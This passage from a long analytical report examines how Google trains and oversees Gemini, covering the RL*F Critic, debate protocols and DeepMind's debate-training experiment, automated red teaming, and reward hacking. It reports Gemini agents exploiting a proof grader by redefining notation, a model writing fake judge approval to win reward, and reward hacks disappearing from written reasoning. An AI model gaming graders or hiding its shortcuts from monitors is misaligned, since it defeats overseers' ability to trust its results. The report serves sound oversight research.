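The Gemini 2.5 report remains the fullest account of the Critic. Google evidently kept using the Critic after the 2.5 models, since the Gemini 3 Pro card still lists critic feedback, but its later descriptions are more general. In an update on responsible AI, Google (2026) says it uses SFT and reinforcement learning to align its models with its content safety policies. This is consistent with either a rubric based on those policies or a reward model trained only on human ratings. The section on model training in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes up about one page of more than ninety.

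The Critic may also matter less for Gemini's safety than its place in RL*F suggests, because Google DeepMind has evidence that SFT is the more important stage for safety behaviour. If that is also true of later models, a flaw in the Critic would do limited damage to behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. It could do more damage to difficult technical answers, where more of what the model learns may come from reinforcement learning.

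### Is the Critic amplified oversight?

There is a reasonable case for treating the Critic as part of the 2025 approach, since it is one of the cheaper judges that Google DeepMind wants to use for most of the judging. If people write the rubrics, the Critic applies human standards to more answers than people could check. It may also detect flaws that raters would miss. If it gives the insecure payment software a lower score for the right reason, Gemini learns to avoid the flaw even though no person saw it.

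The Critic can be wrong, and Google does not describe it as approximating a more reliable judgement or asking for guidance when it is unsure, as the 2025 approach proposes for judges that are cheap to run. A rubric can't replace that more reliable judgement, because people write it before they see the answer. A rubric for contracts can include a requirement that the liability clauses protect the buyer, but it can't include the fact that a definition on page 1,900 undermines a promise on page 40. The Critic has to find that problem itself, and the account of RL*F describes no way for a lawyer to learn whether it did.

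Google describes using a Critic in production training, which is the top of the evidence scale. But this is not amplified oversight as Google describes it, because the grade goes straight into the reward and does not improve anyone's judgement.

Google comes closer to amplified oversight in its evaluations. For Gemini 2.5, automated safety evaluations flagged possible policy violations, and the people who reviewed the flagged responses found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor cases. Here an automatic system points a person to a possible flaw, and the person decides. But reviewing only flagged responses cannot reveal the violations that the system missed. Using such flags in training could also penalise harmless answers and teach Gemini to refuse again.

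Google could use the Critic for rater assistance by showing its assessments to people. Suppose the Critic finds a suspicious line in the payment software. In RL*F as described, it lowers the grade and training continues. With rater assistance, a programmer would check whether the line was a flaw. That decision would be added to the DRM's training data, and Google would also learn how often the Critic was right.

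This could also go wrong, because if a quarter of a model's correct verdicts rest on flawed critiques, raters would often read bad arguments for correct conclusions. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, people followed an AI's verdict too readily when they saw its reasoning, but did better when they saw only the evidence. A Critic might therefore help raters most by pointing to the suspicious line while withholding its grade and explanation.

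## Debate, the method DeepMind said it would focus on

In RL*F as Google describes it, nothing challenges the Critic when it gives a bad answer a good grade. Debate adds a second model that looks for flaws in the first model's answer. The first model can reply, and a judge decides between them. Shah and colleagues write that they plan to focus their amplified oversight work "most heavily on debate", partly because theorists can work out, before superhuman AI exists, which dishonest strategies would win, and partly because researchers can already test parts of the method with language models.

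DeepMind wants theoretical work to find debate rules that give a dishonest debater no advantage, and experiments that imitate the gap in ability between people and superhuman AI. It also suggests trying debate on real tasks, such as assessing difficult code or the accuracy of factual claims, with human experts as judges, and thinks success there could lead to widespread use.

### One debate, step by step

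Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate about a large change to a program. Their example suits the bank's payment software. Researchers often call the two models Alice and Bob. Here Alice has written the software and Bob reviews it. With some invented details, the debate might go like this:

1. Bob claims that the function for converting currencies returns the wrong amount for a certain payment.
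2. Alice goes through the function line by line for that payment and argues that the amount is right.
3. Bob disputes one line, which calls a rounding function from an outside library.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the bank's servers run a different version of the library, which the documentation doesn't describe.
6. A human judge looks up the version and decides who is right.

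The judge has checked one fact without reading the software. This can be enough because Bob chose where to look. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and the debate goes six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom. The judge checks only one of them, but Alice doesn't know in advance which one. She can count on winning only if all million are true, assuming Bob can find any false claim.

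Board games work in a similar way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that no human player could have told DeepMind's AlphaZero which move to make next in Go. But it is easy to see who has won a finished game, and that was enough to train AlphaZero through self-play. If two perfect players finish a game, the result also shows who had the winning position at the start, even though the players had to consider a vast number of games that were never played. Working out who wins such a game is a typical problem in PSPACE. In the same way, a judge who follows one line of argument can settle a question that depends on all of them.

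The PSPACE result assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and does not show that training would produce them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

A dishonest debater might also tell different lies on different paths of the debate. When Bob attacks one line, Alice could claim that the library rounds up, and when he attacks another, that it rounds down. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy, in which Bob can erase Alice's memory of the current argument and ask her which way the library rounds. Her answer then counts in the main debate, and she receives a penalty if she contradicts it.

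### Arguments that hide their flaw

A harder problem arises when Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both models can run a quick standard test and learn that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time if the number is large enough.

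Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does but can only guess which. If Bob guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about them. If only one range contains a factor each time, Bob has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right six times in a row. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so a dishonest debater can win this way without knowing more than its opponent. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

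Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is, so a rater might see only a few sentences whether a contract has ten pages or several thousand. During training, the debaters predict what people would say about each step, and only the judge asks real people. After release, the developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

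The protocol requires a complete argument that the models are able to write. For the payment software, Alice would need documentation that answered every plausible objection in advance. If an AI left a clause out of a contract because of a pattern it couldn't put into words, it would not be able to defend that choice.

### Asking for probabilities

In prover–estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a claim for which Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She receives a larger reward the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she correctly identifies whether it is too high or too low.

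In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Each of Alice's ten claims then has a 90% chance of being true, while the original claim, which needs all ten to be true, is certainly false. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably pick a true claim. Bob's 90% is then off by only ten percentage points, and if Alice does the same in the next round, Bob will be off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains very little by making the problem obscure.

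Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do well on average against any dishonest Alice, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest Alice can also win, but only if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only small effects on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, no single study matters much, because a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority.

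The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the only arguments are unstable. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so each round can contain only a few. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by how the earlier version defined stability.

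*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. In its main example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the claim. With ten such picks, his chance of finding at least one is about 95%.

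If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, and Alice loses if he can show that it is. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it only asks people for their judgements and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

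The stability requirement may be hard to meet for long legal contracts, which Shah and colleagues use to illustrate amplified oversight. A contract protects the buyer only if every important clause works as intended, so one definition on page 1,900 can overturn the conclusion that the buyer is protected. Alice could make the argument more stable if the contract had overlapping protections, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a programmer to provide overlapping tests. Without them, the newer protocols might reject a good contract. Doubly-efficient debate could still accept it, but only if Alice could write out the full argument.

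### Experiments up to 2024

Shah and colleagues could cite only mixed experimental results on debate in 2025. Most early studies used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long texts. The judge saw only short quotations that the debaters chose from the text. Debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later debates helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced them.

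Khan and colleagues (2024) got positive results when they had language models debate QuALITY questions before weaker models and human judges. They improved the debaters' arguments without training them, using methods such as generating several arguments and choosing the best. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of task, including some in which the judge had all the information the debaters had. On those tasks, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge the question directly. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate against themselves, again on QuALITY, and the judge's accuracy improved by about 4%.

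The benefit in these studies may have come largely from the quotations, since a judge who can't read the text learns something from any relevant passage. But the person rating the payment software already has all the code and lacks the time or skill to understand it. A study closer to this situation, in which judges with no coding experience followed debates about code, had mostly negative results.

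Shah and colleagues also list practical obstacles. Debaters have to learn over several turns, in a game with an enormous range of possible strategies. Human judges have limited patience, and AI judges may need a lot of extra training to weigh opposing arguments. Researchers also have trouble choosing tasks, because ordinary human feedback works well enough on easy ones and current models can't usefully debate ones that are too hard.

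### DeepMind's training experiment

The team's first results from training models to debate appeared in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge provides the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and that the researchers did not train further.

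Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The same model played both roles and learned from both. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without Bob and another with a verifiable reward based on the correct answers. For the debate model and the model without Bob, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

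| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with Bob's critiques | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from only three runs without Bob and four with Bob. Kenton and colleagues consider the results after accuracy peaked more important. Accuracy stayed close to its peak with Bob, but without Bob it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model was learning to fool the judge. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so this stability could matter more than the two-point gain.

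Without an opponent, Alice learned to write passages that imitated the judge or an approving Bob. These passages appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one of the problems, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. Alice answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes next. But if k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can fall in any of k + 1 places, or the secretary may already have typed it. Adding up these k + 2 possibilities for every possible set of remaining letters gives the correct total, 704. Alice's solution included imagined approval from Bob and the judge and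 the words "Easy win", and the real judge accepted it.

In a debate about another problem, Alice gave a minimum that the quantities in the question could not reach. Bob explained this in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against Alice.

### Whether the honest debater wins

In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. The drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

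The researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions but rewarded Bob more when Alice lost. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Bob also sometimes raised trivial objections to the wording of a problem, most of which failed to persuade the judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for judging solutions correctly, and Bob learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the right verdict, Bob improved slowly. A debater that can recognise the truth may therefore still struggle to convince the judge of it.

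The problem was worse with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. Bob then often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply helped a good deal. Her accuracy was then nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and no reply, though the replies were often full of capital letters and accusations.

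The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong but convincing answers. Training overcame the instruction, and Alice eventually solved problems about as well as usual, presumably because it was easier to win with a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because it doesn't show what debate would do to a model that had learned a harmful goal in training.

They also tried showing the judge two solutions and having it pick the better one, which resembles how people usually rate Gemini's answers. In this preliminary test, the model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Human raters might do better than this AI judge, but the result is a reason to doubt that comparing answers protects a reward model from persuasive mistakes.

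Other results are also mixed. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model, which had largely mastered them before training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate without training and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

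The DeepMind experiment used no human judges. It provides some evidence that an opponent can expose flaws that a weak AI judge would miss, at least in mathematics and with short critiques, but it does not show that debate improves a person's judgement. People may be better judges than the AI models used in their place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference in its title. But people may also be easier to mislead on questions about values or the quality of advice, where they can't check the answer as they can in mathematics.

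### Debate in Gemini's training

Google's descriptions of how it trained Gemini do not mention debate. In RL*F, the rewards come from the DRM and the Critic. The Deep Think card mentions new reinforcement learning techniques, and the Gemini 3 Pro card, which the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers back to, mentions reinforcement-learning data. Either could in principle include debate, but nothing in Google's wording suggests that it does.

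Researchers often call Bob's role in debate "critic", but the Critic in RL*F has no opponent, and its grade goes into the reward without a judge weighing its reasons. In this respect, RL*F is closer to the version of DeepMind's experiment in which a judge graded Alice alone and the model learned to fool the judge. The comparison is loose, because Google also uses the DRM and automatic checks, can revise the Critic's rubrics, and does not say that the Critic is weaker than the model it grades.

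Deep Think is not debate as oversight either. It runs several lines of reasoning at once, which may improve an answer but does not give a judge a better basis for rewarding the model. Kenton and colleagues similarly distinguish using debate to train models under a weak judge from using it to get better answers from models that are already trained.

In 2024, Google DeepMind described scalable oversight as part of its AGI alignment team's work and said a separate team handled safety training for current Gemini models. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote that their group now focused more on getting its work into production. Their examples included probes that help detect misuse of Gemini and monitors for AI agents inside Google, but they described no production use of debate.

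Large-scale training with something like debate is possible. Li and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique. In the public evidence on Gemini up to 3.1 Pro, debate appears only in published research. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to debate, but do not report that Google used the model or the method in a product.

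## Finding failures: automated red teaming and specification gaming in Gemini

In DeepMind's debate experiment, the researchers supplied the problems and Bob looked for flaws in Alice's solutions. A developer also has to find the prompts on which a model fails. If nobody asks Gemini during training whether a heavy drinker can take ibuprofen every day, nobody will judge its answer, however good the judging method is.

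### Robust training in the 2025 approach

Shah and colleagues deal with this problem through robust training, the step after amplified oversight in their plan. The developer searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, judges its behaviour on them, and trains the model on those judgements. The developer then searches again, because the retrained model may fail on other inputs.

Google DeepMind gives the example of an AI that writes code for human reviewers. Its ordinary changes don't show whether it aims to write good code or to get its changes accepted. Developers could build a mock repository in which the AI has permission to skip reviews, and see whether it pushes through a vulnerability. If it does, they can give that behaviour a low reward, so that the feedback is no longer consistent with the goal of getting changes accepted.

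This only works if the developers notice the vulnerability. If they overlook it, they reward the behaviour they built the repository to expose. The AI might also recognise the repository as a test and behave well only there.

### How Gemini models attack Gemini

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. In the Gemini 2.5 report, Google describes an automated version in which Gemini models do most of the work:

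1. An attacker, which is a Gemini model working from a prompt, receives a target such as one of Google's safety policies.
2. The attacker writes messages to the Gemini model under test, in ordinary language and without access to its internals.
3. A judge, also a Gemini model, scores the reply against a policy. Some judges work from a prompt alone, while others have had fine-tuning for the job.
4. The attacker uses the score to improve its next attempt.

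Suppose an attacker model tries to make Gemini break its policy against medical advice that contradicts consensus. It asks whether ibuprofen is safe after wine, and Gemini correctly mentions the risk of stomach bleeding. The attacker then claims to be printing a label with room for one word, and Gemini answers "safe". The judge records a violation, and the attacker tries more prompts that demand very short answers.

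Google uses the results to build sets of prompts for testing and training. This closely matches robust training, since Google finds inputs on which Gemini fails, has them judged and trains on them. It belongs on the top step of the evidence scale because Google describes using it to train released models.

People influence the verdicts mainly through the policies, which experts supply or Gemini drafts for people to review. As with the Critic's rubrics, a person can approve a policy without seeing the answers a judge will grade with it. The process resembles robust training more than amplified oversight because, as described, it doesn't involve an AI helping a person reach a better verdict on a particular answer.

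The attackers also look for different failures from the ones that most worry Shah and colleagues. They try to get Gemini to break a content policy or give an unhelpful answer. An AI that writes sound code until it gains permission to skip reviews, then inserts a vulnerability, could pass thousands of these tests. To catch it, testers would need a mock repository or similar setup and a judge able to spot the vulnerability.

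Google also looks for problems after release, using what Google describes as a combination of automated systems and human reviews.

### What the violation rates measure

Google reports how often automated red teaming found violations in several models. The older and newer Pro models compare as follows:

| Violations found | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 43.5% | 24.3% |
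| Helpfulness | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Dangerous-content violations fell by about 44% and helpfulness violations by about 31%. The drop in both is encouraging because a model that avoided dangerous content simply by refusing more requests would tend to have more helpfulness violations.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often Gemini fails in ordinary use, because the attackers look for prompts that make it fail. Someone who asks about ibuprofen and wine doesn't face a 24% chance of dangerous advice. The percentages also depend on the attackers' skill, so a model that resists these attackers might still fail against a more inventive one, or against a person who spends a week on a single request.

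The judges' mistakes also affect the figures. Suppose a judge catches 90% of obvious violations but only 30% of subtle ones, and never raises a false alarm. The invented figures below would then produce exactly the rates Google reports for dangerous content.

| Per 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious violations | 450 | 210 |
| Subtle violations | 100 | 180 |
| Violations the judge counts | 435 | 243 |

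In this example, the measured rate falls by 44%, but the total number of violations falls by only 29%, from 550 to 390, and subtle violations become 80% more common. Nothing suggests that this happened with Gemini 2.5, but the two published rates would be the same if it had.

A training set built from these results would have the same gap. Subtle violations make up 46% of the newer model's failures but only 22% of those the judge detects, so training would concentrate on the obvious ones. More attacks would not correct this, because an attacker that learns from the judge's scores gets no reward for eliciting failures the judge misses. It might even learn to elicit harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags as violations.

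Google could use amplified oversight to check the judge. Experts could assess a random sample of answers, including those the judge had passed, with the help of AI critiques. Google could then use their verdicts to estimate how many violations the judge missed and to fine-tune a better judge.

### Gemini agents and a faulty grader

Amplified oversight is supposed to prevent specification gaming, which becomes easier when a model can do more than answer questions. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 was trained in more varied and complex reinforcement learning environments than its predecessors, including some that required several actions and tool use. In such environments, a model may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

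Google DeepMind saw Gemini do this in a 2026 experiment. According to Clark (2026) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, the researchers set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. A program graded the proofs. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that they would detect any attempt and give it no credit. The agents could exchange messages and read every successful submission in a shared library.

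After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found that it could exploit a flaw in the grader by redefining notation inside a submission, which presumably let it prove an easier statement than the one in the problem. For example, if a problem asked for a proof that a set is infinite, an agent might redefine "infinite" to mean "not empty". Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through the library and the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

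The agents reacted in different ways:

- 9% used the exploit without hesitation.
- 5% hesitated at first but then used it.
- 24% refused and objected, for instance by warning other agents or filing bug reports.
- 62% never learned of the exploit, because the problems ran out so quickly.

Among the agents that knew about the exploit, about 37% used it and 63% objected. They all ran on the same model, so whether Gemini 3.1 Pro cheats seems to depend heavily on its situation. Some of the agents that changed their minds had seen the grader accept invalid proofs and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Solved problems also left the shared pool, so an agent working on a real proof could lose its problem to one that cheated and finished much sooner.

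The objecting agents did part of what Shah and colleagues want from an AI assistant. They pointed out a flaw that the grader had missed, and some proposed fixes. But an AI's critique can improve human judgement only if someone reads it before the score counts, and the researchers were not actively monitoring the channel for bug reports. The agents also had no means of stopping the others. A mathematician who read one report and looked at one of the suspicious proofs would probably have seen the problem within minutes.

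The experiment did not train Gemini, and the exploit spread because agents read about it. The consequences could have been worse in reinforcement learning, which would have rewarded invalid proofs on 34 of the 71 problems, including the hardest ones, and made similar tricks more likely on new problems.

The case also shows a risk of relying on verifiable rewards. A program that checks proofs is among the most reliable graders available, but it confirms only that a proof follows from the definitions it receives. A rater still has to check that those definitions match the intended problem.

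### Shortcuts missing from the model's reasoning

By October 2026, Google was assessing its leading models for this kind of behaviour. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon includes an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in the chapter on loss of control, alongside other alignment tests.

Google also reports specification gaming in the small, non-production training run in which the share of reward hacks missing from the model's written thoughts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In the passage Cheng quotes, Google adds that solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common.

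Together, these figures give a rough idea of what happened. Suppose the model produced 100 reward hacks in a batch of answers at the start of training, and that the number of hacks grew in line with the 26% increase:

| Reward hacks in the batch | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the thoughts | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth. The 61% drop in hacking terms is much larger, perhaps because the model also used fewer such words when it did mention a hack. The changes in the number of hacks are only estimates, since the 26% refers to features that tend to accompany hacking rather than to confirmed cases.

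A developer who searched the model's written thoughts for hacking terms would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. This matters for amplified oversight because the ideal judge knows all the AI's reasons, and written thoughts are one of the few places where a real judge can look for them. If training rewards thoughts that look innocent, the judge may lose that evidence without noticing.

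Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than all other current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control what it writes while reasoning. Because the model may be able to leave cheating out of its reasoning, the absence of visible cheating there is weaker evidence that it behaved well, though the benchmark result doesn't show that it hides cheating in practice.

### Where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

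If reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, better rewards might seem the obvious way to make Gemini safer. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behaved much like versions that had only had pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team compared them in four ways:

- **Dilemmas.** The team adapted Petri, a tool for probing models for misaligned behaviour, so that each test consisted of a single prompt. An AI judge recorded how often the model made the wrong decision and how often it seemed to know that it was in a test.
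- **Refusals and unsafe answers.** The tests measured how often the model refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- **Cheating on code.** The model had to improve a solution to an algorithmic problem, and a script that it could not edit timed the result. An AI judge estimated how often the model cheated in some way.
- **User prompts.** The team drew 50,000 random prompts from the free tier of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models. AI judges then looked for various behaviours in the models' thoughts and answers.

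On this task, the later stages of training did not make Gemini much more or less likely to cheat. This is perhaps the most surprising part of the result, because reinforcement learning is the stage where a model gets rewarded for gaming a grader. In response, the team plans to try changing Gemini's behaviour through SFT.

Some tests were better than others at detecting a difference between models. The researchers expected many of the AI judges' findings on the user prompts to be false alarms, which make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of the 50,000 answers, or about 500. If one model misbehaves in 50 answers and the other in 100, and the judge catches every case, it will flag about 550 and 600. The second model's total is only 9% higher, even though it misbehaves twice as often.

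In the coding test, the model could not cheat in the most direct way, by rewriting the timing script, so the test shows little about what it would do with a grader it could alter. The tests also do not recreate the conditions in which agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated on mathematics problems, where they saw others cheat successfully and lost problems to them.

The comparison is also limited in what it can show about reinforcement learning, because the production models were trained with many kinds of reward, and the effects of some may have cancelled out. Suppose rewards for passing unit tests raised the rate of cheating by five percentage points, while the Critic lowered it by five. The production model would then cheat as often as the SFT-only model, even though removing the Critic would make it cheat more. To rule this out, the team would have to repeat the later training without the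 safety rewards and see whether behaviour got worse.

Reinforcement learning may also have influenced the SFT-only models indirectly. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 models partly through distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's predictions. If Google did the same for Gemini 3 Flash, and the larger model had already gone through reinforcement learning, Gemini 3 Flash could have picked up some effects of the rewards before SFT began.

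The team also warned that its finding might not hold for later versions of Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's model cards, the two models date from December 2025 and February 2026, several months before Gemini 4 Argon.

### Better rewards or better examples

For the behaviours the team tested, this finding suggests that better fine-tuning data would probably improve Gemini's safety more than better reward signals would. If a model already refuses dangerous requests at the right rate after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changes that rate, then new examples are a more promising way to change it than a more accurate reward model.

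The inference is weaker for the subtle errors that amplified oversight is meant to catch, because the tests didn't measure them. On difficult technical work, a model also learns from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, including solutions that weren't in any example, so a grader's mistakes are likely to matter more there.

Good judgement is just as important even if SFT matters more than rewards for safety. Google calls its instruction-tuning data "carefully collected and vetted", so someone or something has to decide which examples are good enough. If a reviewer approves an example of payment software without noticing its security flaw, SFT teaches the model to write code with that flaw. A reward model trained on the same reviewer's preferences would probably make the same mistake.

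Amplified oversight can therefore help people choose training examples as well as assign rewards. An AI could point out the suspicious line to a reviewer before they approve the software, just as it could to a rater before they compare two versions. Checking examples may even take less work, since there are probably far fewer of them than there are answers to score in reinforcement learning.

However, checking examples can't replace judging the model's own answers, because a model trained on flawless examples may still make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. Automated red teaming is useful partly because it starts from such mistakes. When Google adds a corrected response to the training set, the new example addresses a mistake Gemini made, provided the judge noticed the error and the correction is sound.

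Google could adapt the interpretability team's method to measure how much improving judgement at this stage would help. It could fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model, one on examples that people reviewed alone and the other on examples they reviewed with AI critiques. Experts could then look for hidden flaws in each copy's outputs without knowing which copy wrote them.

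## How much Google discloses and what silence can show

Only Google could run that experiment, because it requires Gemini's training data. Everyone else has to rely on what Google publishes, and its accounts of training do not clearly describe amplified oversight. Google might not use the methods, might use them without reporting it, or might be developing them for later models. The more likely Google would be to mention a method it used, the stronger the evidence that it did not use these.

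Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Gemini's raters see AI-written critiques, then reads a document that doesn't mention any. If p is the initial probability and m is the chance that the document would mention critiques if Google used them, the new probability is:

p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

The table applies this formula to three kinds of document, with invented values of m.

| Document | m | Probability after reading |
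|---|---|---|
| A short list of training data | 5% | 29% |
| A brief account of training | 40% | 20% |
| A detailed account of how raters work | 80% | 8% |

A gap in a model card is therefore very weak evidence about how Google trained the model. Finding the same gap in five model cards adds little if Google left the subject out of all of them for the same reason.

### Space for training and for testing

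The main text of the Gemini 2.5 report is 38 pages long. Google devotes about a page and a half to how feedback trains the model and about 17 pages to safety and privacy tests.

The Gemini 3 Pro model card names the types of training data and the main techniques. A separate report on the tests for severe risks covers Google's threat models, its results and the findings of outside testers. The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has about one page on model training and about 80 on severe risks.

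Google gave more detail about feedback in some ways up to Gemini 2.5 and has given less since, while it has kept giving more detail about testing. In 2025 it named the DRM and the Critic and explained roughly what each does. But the Gemini 2.5 report has no figure for RL*F comparable to the one from 2023, when Google measured how much people preferred a version of Gemini Pro trained on human feedback to one without that training.

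The type of document explains part of the change. Technical reports are supposed to explain how a model works, and safety reports to justify releasing it. Google had planned one technical report per model family, but for Gemini 3 and 4 the available descriptions of training come from model cards, a data summary and safety reports.

Google can disclose a lot when the details aren't sensitive. The Gemini 2.5 report has about two pages, plus about six in an appendix, on a system that an independent developer, Joel Zhang, built for Gemini to play the video game Pokémon Blue. Google explains that every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticises how the first one is playing. This copy sees the same context as the player and tries to point out hallucinations. Google also admits that the criticism sometimes left the player fixated on false beliefs. It gives no comparable details about the Critic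 that helps to train Gemini.

### Google's transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Google lost six points and ended up in a middle group that averaged 36. The team had changed many of the indicators, which may account for some of the decline. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

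Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, prints Google's answers about Gemini 2.5 Pro beside the scores. Google earned eight of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into building the model. The entries closest to feedback are:

| Indicator | Score | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of new human-generated data | 0 | Withheld for safety and security reasons |
| Instructions to data workers | 0 | A general guideline to provide verified instructions |
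| Labour practices | 0 | General guidelines, such as pay above the local living wage |
| Sources of synthetic data | 1 | Gemini 1.5 and 2.X models |
| Purpose of synthetic data | 1 | Includes finding harmful behaviour and producing responses for DRM training |
| Stages of training | 1 | Data filtering and pretraining, SFT, reinforcement learning from human feedback |

The missing rater instructions matter most for amplified oversight, because if raters saw an AI critique before choosing between two answers, their instructions would almost certainly explain what to do with it.

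The point for describing the stages of training is much less informative, because a company could earn it without disclosing whether its raters have any help. Google earned it with a list that leaves out the Critic, though its next answer mentions critic feedback.

Google submitted its own answers, so the zeros probably don't mean that researchers overlooked something it had published. Google isn't unusual in this. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose tests of their models but are especially secretive about training data. They suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Their scores for Google apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, not to Gemini 3 or 4.

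### The security argument

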